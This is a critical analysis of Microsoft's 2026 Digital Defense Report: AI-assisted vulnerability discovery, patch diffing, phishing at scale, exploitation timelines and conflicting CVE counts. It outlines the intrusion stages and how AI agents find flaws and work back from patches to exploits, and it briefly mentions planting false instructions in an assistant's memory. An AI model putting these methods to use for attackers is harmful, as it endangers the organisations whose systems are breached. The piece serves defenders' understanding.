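# AI-driven vulnerability discovery, phishing and autonomous intrusion in Microsoft's October 2026 report

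## What the report is and how a cyberattack proceeds

The Microsoft Digital Defense Report is a yearly survey of cyberattacks and defences against them, published by the American software company Microsoft. In the 2026 edition, released on 1 October, Microsoft (2026) mainly argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is making attacks faster and sophisticated attacks cheaper, and that AI agents are beginning to carry out more of the steps that human attackers used to perform. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Defenders can use the same technology, but Microsoft judges that attackers have gained from it first.

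### Who wrote it, and what period it covers

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) described the October 2025 edition as the sixth, so the 2026 edition is the seventh. It is just over a hundred pages long. About a fifth of it is a chapter on AI, and the rest covers state-backed hackers, organised crime and how companies and governments can prepare. Part of the AI chapter is about attacks on AI systems, such as planting false instructions in an assistant's memory, rather than attackers' own use of AI.

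Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, and Mike Yeh, one of its senior lawyers, signed the opening statement. Cox also wrote the announcement on the company's security blog, *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Cox, 2026). Two more executives, Tanmay Ganacharya and Wes Malaby, wrote a ten-minute web version under the report's name, Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026). All four work for a company that sells security software, and one of the report's main pieces of advice is to "defend with AI". Microsoft therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that attacks are speeding up. This isn't evidence against the finding, but it is a good reason to check where each figure came from.

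Unless otherwise noted, the data cover July 2025 to June 2026, and comparisons with "2025" refer to the twelve months before that. *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026* (Microsoft, 2026), a summary for security chiefs dated 3 November, places the first real-world autonomous attacks in July 2026, just after the reporting year ended. These attacks have drawn the most attention, but the year's statistics presumably do not include them.

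### How much Microsoft sees

Microsoft's products run on a large share of the world's office computers, and the company also operates one of the largest clouds. Microsoft says it collects more than 165 trillion security signals a day from these sources. A single signal may record only one person logging in. The signals come from computers, phones, cloud services and the systems that check people's sign-ins, according to the previous edition (Microsoft, 2025). The company also screens 5.2 billion emails on an average day and blocks about 4.7 million new malicious files.

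The daily signal count is not a measure of danger. It grew by roughly 65% in a year, from the more than 100 trillion given in the 2025 edition. Over the same year, the number of emails screened rose by 4%, from 5 billion, and the number of new malicious files blocked rose by about as much, from 4.5 million. Daily detections of risky sign-ins and accounts fell from 38 million to 31 million. The growth in signals may have come from more customers, more products or more detailed logging, but it did not come from a matching growth in the things Microsoft blocked.

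### Four kinds of evidence

Most of the report's large numbers come from telemetry, the data that security products send back about what they detect on customers' systems. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, a news article for the trade outlet Infosecurity Magazine, reports that 15% of incidents in 2025 and 24% in 2026 began with an attack on an application open to the internet. Telemetry is good for counting incidents, but it is much harder to determine their causes from it. A log can show that someone broke in through a web server, but seldom whether they found the flaw with a language model or read about it on a forum. Coker calls the link between AI and the rise from 15% to 24% "likely", and it would be hard to justify a stronger claim from telemetry alone.

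Telemetry is also skewed by which products collect it. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), a column that discusses the previous edition, gives the example of a firm that sells email security and therefore sees mostly email attacks. Microsoft sells a far wider range of products, but it still learns little from telemetry about organisations that use none of them, or about attacks that its products fail to detect.

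After a break-in, a customer can call in specialists to reconstruct what happened. Microsoft has named its own Detection and Response Team as the source of its incident data for the year to June 2025. Investigators can often establish how the intruder got in, what he did next and how long each step took. They cannot tell how common an attack of that kind is overall, because they only see organisations that noticed something and asked for help. The 2025 edition reported that attackers collected data in 80% of "reactive engagements", the cases in which customers called Microsoft in. The share among all intrusions could be a good deal lower, because a firm that has lost nothing has less reason to call.

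These two kinds of evidence can give different answers about the same year. The previous edition, which drew on investigations, found that 28% of breaches from July 2024 to June 2025 began with phishing or other social engineering. Social engineering means tricking people rather than machines, and phishing is the form that uses deceptive messages to get recipients to give up credentials or run harmful code. Coker, reporting telemetry from the new edition, gives 7% for phishing and 15% for social engineering in the same year, or 22% in total if the two categories do not overlap. Both figures could be correct, because the two sources count different events and may classify them differently. But comparing the previous edition's 28% with a figure from the new edition's telemetry would mix the effect of changing sources with any real change in attacks.

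Microsoft also draws on its red team, staff who attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. A red team can prove that an attack works, which counting cannot do, but it has no special knowledge of whether criminals are using that attack. In a passage that Coker quotes, Microsoft writes of weaknesses in the management of accounts and access that "most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI". It blames an old problem, accounts that hold too much access all the time under rules that nobody enforces.

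The remaining evidence comes from other organisations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign that used AI. Sysdig, a cloud security company, documented an automated ransomware attack in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on a simulated company network, and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Some of this evidence fills gaps that Microsoft could not. For example, a company that runs a language model may be able to read an attacker's prompts, which do not appear in the victim's logs. Each source has different limits, however. A test on a simulated network measures what a model can do under the conditions of the test, and an entry in CISA's catalogue establishes that somebody exploited a flaw but not how they found it.

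### An attack on a small company

A hypothetical firm of thirty people makes and fits kitchens. Its office server holds the accounts and customer files, customers upload floor plans to its website, and a bookkeeper pays the suppliers.

The upload page runs on another company's software, which has a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend to allow. This one lets a stranger take control of the web server. A researcher notices the flaw and reports it. The software company writes a patch, a change to the program that fixes the flaw. The flaw also receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to Microsoft, the catalogue gained nearly 40,000 entries in the first half of 2026. Nobody at the kitchen firm is responsible for reading them, so the firm doesn't install the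 patch for weeks.

Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old version of the program with the patched one to see what changed, and so where the flaw was. In the Microsoft summary for security chiefs, Microsoft's red team writes that "a patch is also a disclosure". The attacker then builds an exploit, a working means of attacking that particular vulnerability (weaponisation), and uses it against the firm's server (exploitation). The attacker doesn't need to have heard of the kitchen firm, because a search for machines still running the old version will find its server along with many others.

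Microsoft says attackers use AI throughout this stage. Coker reports that they use models to look for vulnerabilities in source code, in finished programs whose source code they do not have, and in the systems that run AI models. AI also helps them work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes more quickly and reliably. This second use probably matters more for a firm like this one, because its weak point is already public knowledge and the effort needed to turn that knowledge into an exploit has protected it so far.

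If the website had been secure, the attacker could have targeted the bookkeeper instead. She gets a message that seems to come from the firm's timber supplier and asks her to sign in to see a corrected invoice. She then types her password into a fake sign-in page. Microsoft's (2026) web page for the report lists people among the most heavily exploited ways in, and mentions both phishing and tricks that persuade users to run harmful code on their own machines. A careful swindler could always tailor a message to one victim with an hour or two of research. AI lets the attacker write to thousands of bookkeepers at once and still include the right supplier and a plausible sum in each message.

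Either route ends in initial access, the step by which an attacker first gets into a victim's systems. A third route, buying access, requires no skill. Microsoft describes a criminal economy of specialists in which "access brokers" break into systems and sell that access to others, so the person who now turns to the kitchen firm's files may have bought his way in.

So far the attacker controls one web server or one mailbox, and neither is worth much. He installs malware, which is software written to do harm, in this case a small program that will let him back in if the firm closes the first hole. AI tools can write malware for a single campaign. Security products recognise many malicious files from earlier attacks, so a program used in only one place is harder for them to recognise. Next he looks for credentials, such as a password in a settings file or an administrator's saved login. These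 allow lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised system to others in the same organisation. From the web server he reaches the office server, finds the customer files and copies them out.

Microsoft's boldest claim about speed concerns this part of the attack. Coker and WinFuture's *Microsoft warnt* (2026), a German news account, both report that AI can cut the search for credentials, lateral movement and data theft from days to minutes. Microsoft's own wording varies. The opening statement says that AI compresses "the security cycle" from days to minutes but doesn't define the cycle, while the web version describes portions of the attack going "from days to seconds". The press accounts are easier to check because they name the steps. The summary for security chiefs gives a much longer time for a whole attack. A ransomware group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-1175 has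 gone from exploiting a vulnerability in a web-facing system to launching its ransomware in as little as 24 hours.

The time saved matters more when the victim has many machines. Searching a company with thousands of them used to take an intruder days, which gave defenders their best chance to notice him. A firm with one server has little to search, and a skilled intruder might need only an afternoon even without help.

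Nobody at the kitchen firm has noticed the intruder. On Friday night he starts the ransomware, malware that scrambles the victim's files so that only someone with a secret key can restore them. He leaves a note demanding money for the key. He also has copies of the customer files, which he can still threaten to publish if the firm can recover from backups and refuses to pay. Some thieves don't scramble any files and only threaten to publish the ones they copied.

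The intruder in this example was a person who didn't need a language model for any step, but could have used AI for one or more tasks, or handed a series of steps to an AI agent. Microsoft acknowledges that the uses of AI it describes are not new methods of attack, and says the problem is a "quantitative increase in the scale and speed of attacks". WinFuture reports that in most of the campaigns Microsoft has observed, people still choose the targets, make decisions and control the complicated steps.

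## Finding software vulnerabilities with AI

Discovery is the step at which someone learns that a particular vulnerability exists. The flaw may have been in the program for years by then. An attacker must still weaponise and exploit it to do any harm. Public disclosure, which tells everyone else about the flaw, is a separate step.

The researcher who found the flaw in the kitchen firm's upload page reported it to the software company and didn't use it to attack anyone. But an attacker who finds a flaw first has a strong reason to keep quiet, because the exploit will work until someone else notices. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists, so called because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it.

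AI could speed up any one of these steps without affecting the others, but Microsoft doesn't always distinguish between them. In its summary for security chiefs, Microsoft writes that discovery and weaponisation together now often need "only a well-written prompt". Most of the evidence about AI and discovery concerns researchers and software makers. There is less evidence about attackers, and much of it concerns flaws that were already public.

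### How a model searches a program

To find vulnerabilities, a model starts by reading a program's code. Source code, the text that programmers write, is the easiest to read because its names and comments show what the program is meant to do. Many companies ship only the compiled version, which consists of machine instructions without most of those names and comments. Tools called decompilers turn the instructions back into rough source code that a model can read.

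While reading the code, the model forms a hypothesis about where the program might do something its author did not intend. Suppose the software behind the kitchen firm's upload page lets only staff replace files on the server, but elsewhere in the code a programmer added an exception for the company's test system and forgot to remove it. The model might hypothesize that a stranger could pass for the test system. To test this, an AI agent runs a private copy of the program and tries to replace a file as a stranger. If the file changes, the agent repeats the attempt on a clean copy to check that the result wasn't an accident of the first run. If the file doesn't change, some other check may be blocking the request, and the agent revises the hypothesis or drops it.

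Older tools would probably miss this flaw. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to try to crash it, but the forgotten exception causes no crash. Static analysis searches code for patterns known to be dangerous, and the exception looks like ordinary code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes finding such flaws as a particular strength of language models, which can compare what the developer evidently intended with an exception that contradicts it. At that time, models still struggled with the complicated access rules in large companies' software.

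The two approaches also work together. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built its AI search on top of its existing fuzzing system. It found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

Microsoft announced its own system for finding vulnerabilities in *Defense at AI speed* (2026). An outside summary, also titled *Defense at AI Speed*, describes more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Some agents audit the code, some debate whether a suspected flaw is real, some remove duplicates, and "provers" try to show that an attacker could exploit what remains. The system found 16 of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched in May. A well-written prompt may be enough to find some flaws, but Microsoft evidently needs much more for its own code.

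### Candidates and confirmed flaws

Most of that machinery checks findings rather than producing them. A model can suggest flaws faster than any team can test them, and a suggestion that looks right may be wrong because of a safeguard elsewhere in the program.

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, uses a similar system. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that one agent labels each candidate vulnerability confirmed, disproven or rejected. A consultant then tries to reproduce each confirmed one by hand and discards any that fail.

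A count of candidates is therefore a poor measure of discovery. In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its Claude models to search other organisations' software for vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs*, a German article on the surge (Cornelißen, 2026), reports that by 9 November the security company VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with 442 published CVEs, less than 2% of the number of findings. Many of the other findings may be real, because finders often wait for a patch before they publish, and one CVE can cover several findings. But nobody outside the project can tell how many are.

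Published exploit code has the same problem. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. Their most common reason for rejecting an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. AI-written descriptions and placeholders were more common than AI-written exploits, whether working or fake.

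Attackers have less checking to do than defenders. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can often test it on his own copy of the software. He still has to test it, because an exploit that fails on a real target gains him nothing and may alert the victim.

### How many vulnerabilities 2026 produced

Microsoft's figures for CVEs in 2026 do not agree. The web version of its report gives nearly 40,000 for the first half of the year, "putting the year on track to roughly double". The total for 2026 would be just under 80,000 if this means double the half-year figure, or about 96,000 if it means double the 2025 total, which Cornelißen puts at 48,150.

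The summary for security chiefs gives an estimate of 72,000 instead. That would mean only about 32,000 new entries in the second half of the year, fewer than in the first half, even though Microsoft described the growth as accelerating. The estimate is probably older than the half-year count. It is close to the mid-year forecast of about 66,000 from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, as cited in Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026).

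All of these figures turned out too low, with weeks of the year still to go.

| Basis | CVEs in 2026 |
|---|---|
| FIRST's mid-year forecast | about 66,000 |
| Microsoft's estimate | 72,000 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | just under 80,000 |
| Total for 2025, doubled | about 96,000 |
| VulnCheck's count on 13 November | 100,222 |

In *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, a news article for the French site Clubic, Loupia (2026) reported that VulnCheck's count was more than double the total for all of 2025. Cornelißen reported that another public tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 on the morning of 14 November.

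The forecasters seem to have missed a sharp rise in monthly CVEs in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of vulnerability statistics, shows 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months of the year, or about 7,200 a month. If CVE.ICU counts the same way, nearly 40,000 more followed in the next two and a half months, or about 16,000 a month.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* records 21,667 vulnerability disclosures in the first half of 2026, a rise of only 8%, which is slower than the growth in CVEs. Flashpoint, a security company, gathers disclosures itself, so its figure depends on its own methods and staff. The difference suggests that some of the growth in CVEs comes from how organisations assign CVE numbers.

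Zero Day Clock partly attributes the increase in published CVE entries to the CVE programme allowing more organisations to issue numbers. GitHub and VulnCheck expanded their cataloguing and added old records, according to Help Net Security. Microsoft now assigns CVEs to flaws in its cloud services even when it has fixed them and customers don't need to do anything, according to The Stack's *Defender under attack, HTTP/2 bomb, and other record Patch Tuesday notes*. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), an article from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny.

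The new entries are also less severe on average. Trend Micro reports that the share of vulnerabilities rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown.

### Who finds the flaws in the catalogue

The part of the increase that comes from AI is mostly the work of researchers, not attackers. Loupia reports VulnCheck's view that researchers found most of the year's vulnerabilities with the help of AI. Cornelißen quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing".

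This is a judgement more than a measurement. In VulnCheck's half-yearly study, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) combined two lists of flaws credited to AI and counted 1,061, equal to only about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of the year. Both statements could be true, because finders don't have to say which tools they used and the sharpest growth came after Garrity's study.

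Software makers account for some of the clearest increases. In March and early April, Google's security notices for its Chrome browser listed a handful of flaws "reported by Google". The notice of 5 May listed 100. SecurityWeek's *Google's Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* attributes the increase to Google's use of AI. Microsoft patched a record 206 vulnerabilities in June. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the company had warned customers to expect a large number as it applied its own AI system to its products.

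Attackers don't request CVEs for the flaws they discover, so these flaws enter the catalogue only if someone else finds them or catches an attacker using them. Changes in the CVE count therefore don't reliably show how much attackers are discovering, and even a large number of their discoveries may not affect the count for months. Microsoft is fairly careful on this point in the web version of its report, where it credits AI with helping "researchers and defenders" find weaknesses faster and says that attackers use the same technology to increase the speed and scale of their operations.

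### The share that attackers exploit

Attackers who discover no flaws themselves can still benefit when more are published, because each one is a possible target. VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities it knows attackers have exploited. Cornelißen reports that in mid-November the list had 1,363 entries for 2026, about 1.4% of the year's CVEs, and that this share had remained stable.

Even if the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stays the same, the number they exploit grows with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 vulnerabilities and 1,400 of 100,000. Defenders would then have twice as many exploited flaws to fix, and would have to pick them out from twice as many that attackers don't exploit.

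The real figures since the summer follow this pattern. Garrity counted 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. This was also 1.4% of the CVEs that VulnCheck counted, which implies a total of about 35,000. By mid-November, the number of exploited vulnerabilities and the total number of CVEs had both nearly tripled since June. The exploited count rose by about 870 in those four and a half months, compared with 495 in the previous six.

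In July, Garrity had found that published CVEs were up 45% from the second half of 2025, while exploited flaws were up only 10%. He warned that it was too early to tell whether exploitation would catch up. The November figures suggest that it began to, although such a sudden jump may partly reflect changes in what VulnCheck could observe or chose to list.

The share of CVEs that are exploited has fallen since its peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited vulnerabilities to its list in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's CVEs. The 1,363 entries by mid-November were 54% more than in all of 2025. At the same pace, the year would end with about 1,570, or 78% more.

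The 1.4% compares the exploited flaws that VulnCheck added in a period with the CVEs that appeared in the same period. Cornelißen calls it the share of flaws that attackers exploit, but the two groups only partly overlap. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's study, 148 of the 495 exploited vulnerabilities had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation.

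Only 422 (47.7%) of the 884 exploited flaws counted for 2025 had CVE numbers from that year. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* compares those 422 with the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025 and gets about 1%. This comes closer to the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw by the end of the year it appears. The chance over the flaw's whole life must be higher.

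Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of CVE entries. Letting more organisations issue CVE numbers increases the number of entries without affecting how many flaws attackers exploit, so the share can fall even when the danger has not changed. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to the danger, but it is incomplete. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities, and only 12 of those 61 were in the American government's catalogue.

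Attackers do not seem unusually drawn to flaws that researchers find with AI. Of Garrity's 1,061 flaws, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 2.2%, which rules out a large difference from the usual rate but not a moderate one.

### Flaws that attackers found themselves

The best-documented case of attackers using AI to find an unknown flaw comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 11 May. The report describes prominent criminal groups planning to attack many systems at once through a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Their exploit used a zero-day to skip the second step of the tool's two-step login, but an attacker would still have needed a valid password for the first.

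The plan does not seem to have got far. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks that finding it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably also interfered, and calls this the first confirmed case of its kind.

"Confirmed" fits the claim that AI wrote the exploit better than the claim that AI found the flaw. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model supported both discovering and weaponising the flaw. Its direct evidence is the style of the script, which contained textbook-like explanations, detailed help menus and an invented severity score. The style is a good reason to believe that a model wrote the script, but it is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. The flaw was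 a fixed exception that a developer had written into the login check, much like the forgotten exception in the upload page. Flaws of this type do point towards AI, though human researchers find them too.

Google also describes hackers linked to China and North Korea using AI to look for vulnerabilities. One group, which Google calls UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and used it to study the software in TP-Link routers and file-transfer programs. Others experimented with an add-on for Anthropic's Claude that holds more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases, so that the model could draw on them while reading new code. None of these cases establishes that the hackers found a new flaw this way. The North Korean group APT45 used AI to weaponise known flaws rather than discover new ones, sending thousands of prompts to analyse existing CVEs and check exploits for them.

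Google published two further reports in the autumn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from 30 September, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and the types of flaw people find. It drew on disclosure and exploitation statistics, which include a flaw discovered by an attacker only after somebody else has noticed it. A second *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to systems of several agents. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that one such system had weaponised flaws in real attacks. A system can weaponise a flaw that somebody else discovered, so these attacks do not by themselves show that AI found the flaws.

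Public cases give only a lower limit on how often attackers find flaws with AI, because attackers have no reason to reveal their methods and most exploits carry no obvious trace of them. Counting zero-days is a less direct test. If AI were helping attackers find many more unknown flaws, more vulnerabilities should show signs of exploitation by the day their CVE is published. But in Garrity's figures, such vulnerabilities fell from 28.93% of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, and from about 128 per half-year to 116. The number exploited only after publication rose from about 314 per half-year to 379.

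The test misses zero-days that nobody has caught yet, and it stops in June, before the sharpest growth in both published and exploited flaws. But for the period Microsoft's report covers, it suggests that the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public.

### Break-ins through internet-facing applications

The share of incidents that began with an attack on an internet-facing application rose from 15% to 24%. The reporter, Coker, thinks the likely cause is attackers' use of AI to discover vulnerabilities. This explanation appears to be his own, because he neither quotes Microsoft for it nor attributes it to the company, though he does so for other claims in the same article.

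The rise itself is plausible. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found in 2026 that exploiting software flaws had become the leading cause of breaches for the first time, ahead of stolen credentials and phishing, The Stack reports. Because Verizon uses different data, its finding is useful support for the rise, but it does not show what caused it. A share can also rise because other kinds of attack become less common, even if the number of break-ins through applications stays the same.

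Whether the flaws were new matters more for Coker's explanation, because attackers' AI-assisted discovery could not explain the rise if they had mostly used flaws that were already public. Microsoft's 15% and 24% figures do not separate new flaws from old ones, but the surrounding evidence points to old ones. According to the Microsoft summary for security chiefs, the intruders in the AI-orchestrated intrusions that the company has observed consistently got in through exposed services "running known-vulnerable software". One would most expect to see AI-discovered flaws in these cases, but there are too few of them to represent all incidents.

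Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that 163 of the 495 exploited vulnerabilities VulnCheck counted were in content management systems, the programs that run many ordinary websites. Another 68 were in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. More than three quarters of the 495 were public before the first known attack. In the first week of September, decoy servers whose data appear on Zero Day Clock recorded attempts to exploit flaws with CVE numbers from 2017 and 2018.

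AI-assisted discovery may still have contributed to the rise indirectly. When researchers find and publish more flaws, attackers have more to choose from, even if they don't use AI themselves.

A case from November shows how quickly attackers can exploit newly published flaws, whatever tools were used to find them. More than 100 CVEs appeared that month for OpenEMR, a free program for keeping medical records. VulnCheck published many of them in two batches, the first on 8 November, and set up decoy servers running the vulnerable software in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the new flaws within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, from only 12 internet addresses.

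## How quickly a flaw becomes an attack

Attackers went after OpenEMR less than a day after the flaws were published. People who say that AI has made attacks faster may mean this interval or a different one. Microsoft (2026) says the "security cycle" has gone from "days to minutes" but doesn't define the term. Its more specific figures cover five separate intervals, only one of which has gone from days to minutes. Four of the figures come from Microsoft's summary for security chiefs, and Coker reports the last.

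| Interval | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Microsoft's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to weaponisation | someone discovers the flaw "in the wild" | a working exploit exists | median under 24 hours |
| Disclosure to exploitation | the flaw becomes public | attackers use it on a real target | single-digit days |
| Start of a cloud container to first attempt | a customer starts the container | the first exploit attempt reaches it | median 5.3 hours |
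| Break-in to ransomware | the attacker exploits a web-facing system | the ransomware runs | as little as 24 hours, for one group |
| Work after entry | the attacker controls a first system | he has found credentials, moved to other systems and copied data | from days to minutes |

These times cannot be added together to get the length of one attack. A customer may start a container years after the flaw in it became public, and an intruder can work quickly after getting in with a stolen password instead of an exploit.

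### From discovery to a working exploit

The median of under 24 hours is hard to interpret because its starting point is unclear. In security, "in the wild" means in real attacks. If the time is measured from when someone first catches attackers using a flaw, those attackers already have an exploit, so the figure must describe how soon other people build one. If it is measured from when anyone first finds the flaw, that date is often private. WinFuture says, more cautiously, that the time from discovery to exploitation "can" be well under 24 hours. That describes the fast cases rather than the median, and it measures the time to an attack rather than to a finished exploit.

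The end of the interval is uncertain too. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. The number of vulnerabilities with an exploit in the same year grew by 16.5%, but much of that growth came with AI-generated code, some of which did not work or was misleading. Measuring the interval up to the first published code will therefore show faster weaponisation even where nobody has a working attack.

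A longer average time to exploitation doesn't always mean that organizations are safer, because attackers may be saving flaws for valuable targets. WinFuture reports Microsoft's warning that well-equipped attackers could collect vulnerabilities and hold them back for later.

### Why a patch is also a disclosure

Microsoft's red team calls a patch a disclosure because anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them. Suppose the company behind the kitchen firm's upload page fixes the flaw by deleting the forgotten exception for its test system. Its notice to customers may mention only a security improvement, but anyone who compares the two versions can see which condition was removed from the upload code and infer what the old version allowed.

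Most updates are messier than that. One patch may change hundreds of places in a program, many of them to add features or tidy the code. To find the flaw, someone has to pick out the change that matters for security, work out what could go wrong without it, and check whether an outsider can reach that part of the program. Skilled people did this long before language models existed. A model can speed up the reading by going through every change, discarding the unrelated ones and proposing explanations for the rest. An AI agent can then test an explanation by trying an attack on private copies of both versions. If the attack works on the old copy but fails on the new one, it has probably hit the flaw that the patch fixed.

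Turning a patch into an exploit is easier than discovering a flaw. A security patch confirms that a flaw exists and narrows down where it is, whereas a search of a whole program may have nothing to find. AI may well help attackers exploit patched flaws earlier and more reliably than it helps them find zero-days. A researcher interviewed by CyberScoop about the vulnerabilities of 2025 said that attackers already run "fully automated analysis pipelines", and that defenders should expect them to turn patches into exploits "in short order".

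An attacker cannot compare versions until the patch exists, so the method cannot speed up the use of a zero-day. It is also useless against a system that already has the patch. Microsoft concludes that the speed of patching now matters more than whether a patch is available. A cloud provider can often fix a flaw in its service for all its customers before it publishes anything.

### From disclosure to exploitation

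Microsoft claims that this window has shrunk to single-digit days, citing CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA added more than 110 vulnerabilities to the catalogue between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. According to SecurityWeek, a vulnerability qualifies only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy, such as a patch.

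Because of the second condition, the catalogue cannot show how quickly attackers exploit flaws in general. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 new flaws, about the rate in VulnCheck's figures, and eight of those 14 within a week, the median time to exploitation is under a week. But they have exploited only 0.8% of the 1,000 in that week. There is no median for all 1,000, because attackers never exploit most of them. Microsoft's median of under 24 hours has the same limit, because it covers only flaws that somebody has weaponised.

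The median is still useful to people who install patches. On the day a flaw is disclosed, they can't tell whether it will be one of the 14 that attackers choose, and the median is a rough estimate of how long they have if it is. They may have even less time, because CISA can add a flaw to its catalogue only after it has evidence of an attack.

Exploitation appears much slower in VulnCheck's longer list. Garrity sorted its entries by the time between a CVE's publication and the earliest evidence of exploitation.

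| Earliest evidence of exploitation | Flaws added in 2025 (12 months) | Flaws added in the first half of 2026 (6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 | 75 |
| 32 days to a year after | 228 | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 | 56 |
| More than 2 years after | 228 | 92 |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The median fell from 120 days to 80, so exploitation got faster by this measure. But only 39% of the flaws in the 2026 column had evidence of exploitation within a month of publication, while most of CISA's additions were on its list within a week. Both lists contain only exploited flaws, but the figures differ this much because the lists include different ones. VulnCheck's list is several times as long as CISA's.

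The second row of the table is the most relevant to the question of AI, because faster patch comparison should show up there. In six months, attackers exploited 75 flaws in the month after publication, almost as many as in the whole of 2025. The half-yearly number exploited on or before the day of publication fell slightly. Garrity stresses that the total for the first month was flat. He grouped flaws by the half-year in which their CVEs appeared and found roughly 200 exploited within 31 days, compared with 196 and 194 in the groups he used from 2024 and 2025.

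The shift may have other causes. Far more CVEs appeared in 2026, so attackers had more new flaws to choose from. Earlier CVE publication may also explain some of the change. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that attackers exploit some flaws after an advisory makes them public but before the CVE appears. If CVEs now appear sooner, the same attack moves from the first row to the second even if attackers are no faster. That probably can't explain the whole shift, because the second row grew by about 35 per half-year while the first shrank by only 12. The figures are consistent with AI speeding up patch comparison, but they don't show which tools attackers used in any of the 75 cases.

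The share exploited by the day of publication has no steady trend. In the first half of 2026 it fell back to about its 2024 level, which *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put at 23.6%.

In its study of 2025, the security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5. Exploitation of newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores rose from 71 cases to 146. These numbers support Microsoft's "single-digit days", at least for the serious flaws that CISA lists. They also suggest that the window was already this short before most of Microsoft's reporting year. Virtualization Review wrote of the previous edition of Microsoft's report that a window once measured in weeks could now be days or even hours.

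### A negative time to exploit

Google's measure looks the most alarming. In *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's Mandiant investigators, Kutscher (2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average began exploiting a flaw a week before its patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the mean as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024.

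A few zero-days that attackers used for months before a patch can pull the mean time from patch to exploitation below zero. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. Yet the median is plus three, and nine of the ten patches arrived in time for anyone who installed them within two days. Google's real cases may look quite different, but readers can't tell from the mean alone whether there were many zero-days or a few that attackers had used for a long time.

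A negative mean is also weak evidence of AI-assisted patch comparison, which can only bring the time from patch to exploit down towards zero. The mean can fall below zero only if attackers use some flaws before a patch exists. Most of the fall had happened by 2024, before the AI-orchestrated campaigns that Microsoft describes. Kutscher reports that attackers are using AI to speed up their work, but writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches "were the direct result of AI".

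### Attempts on new cloud containers

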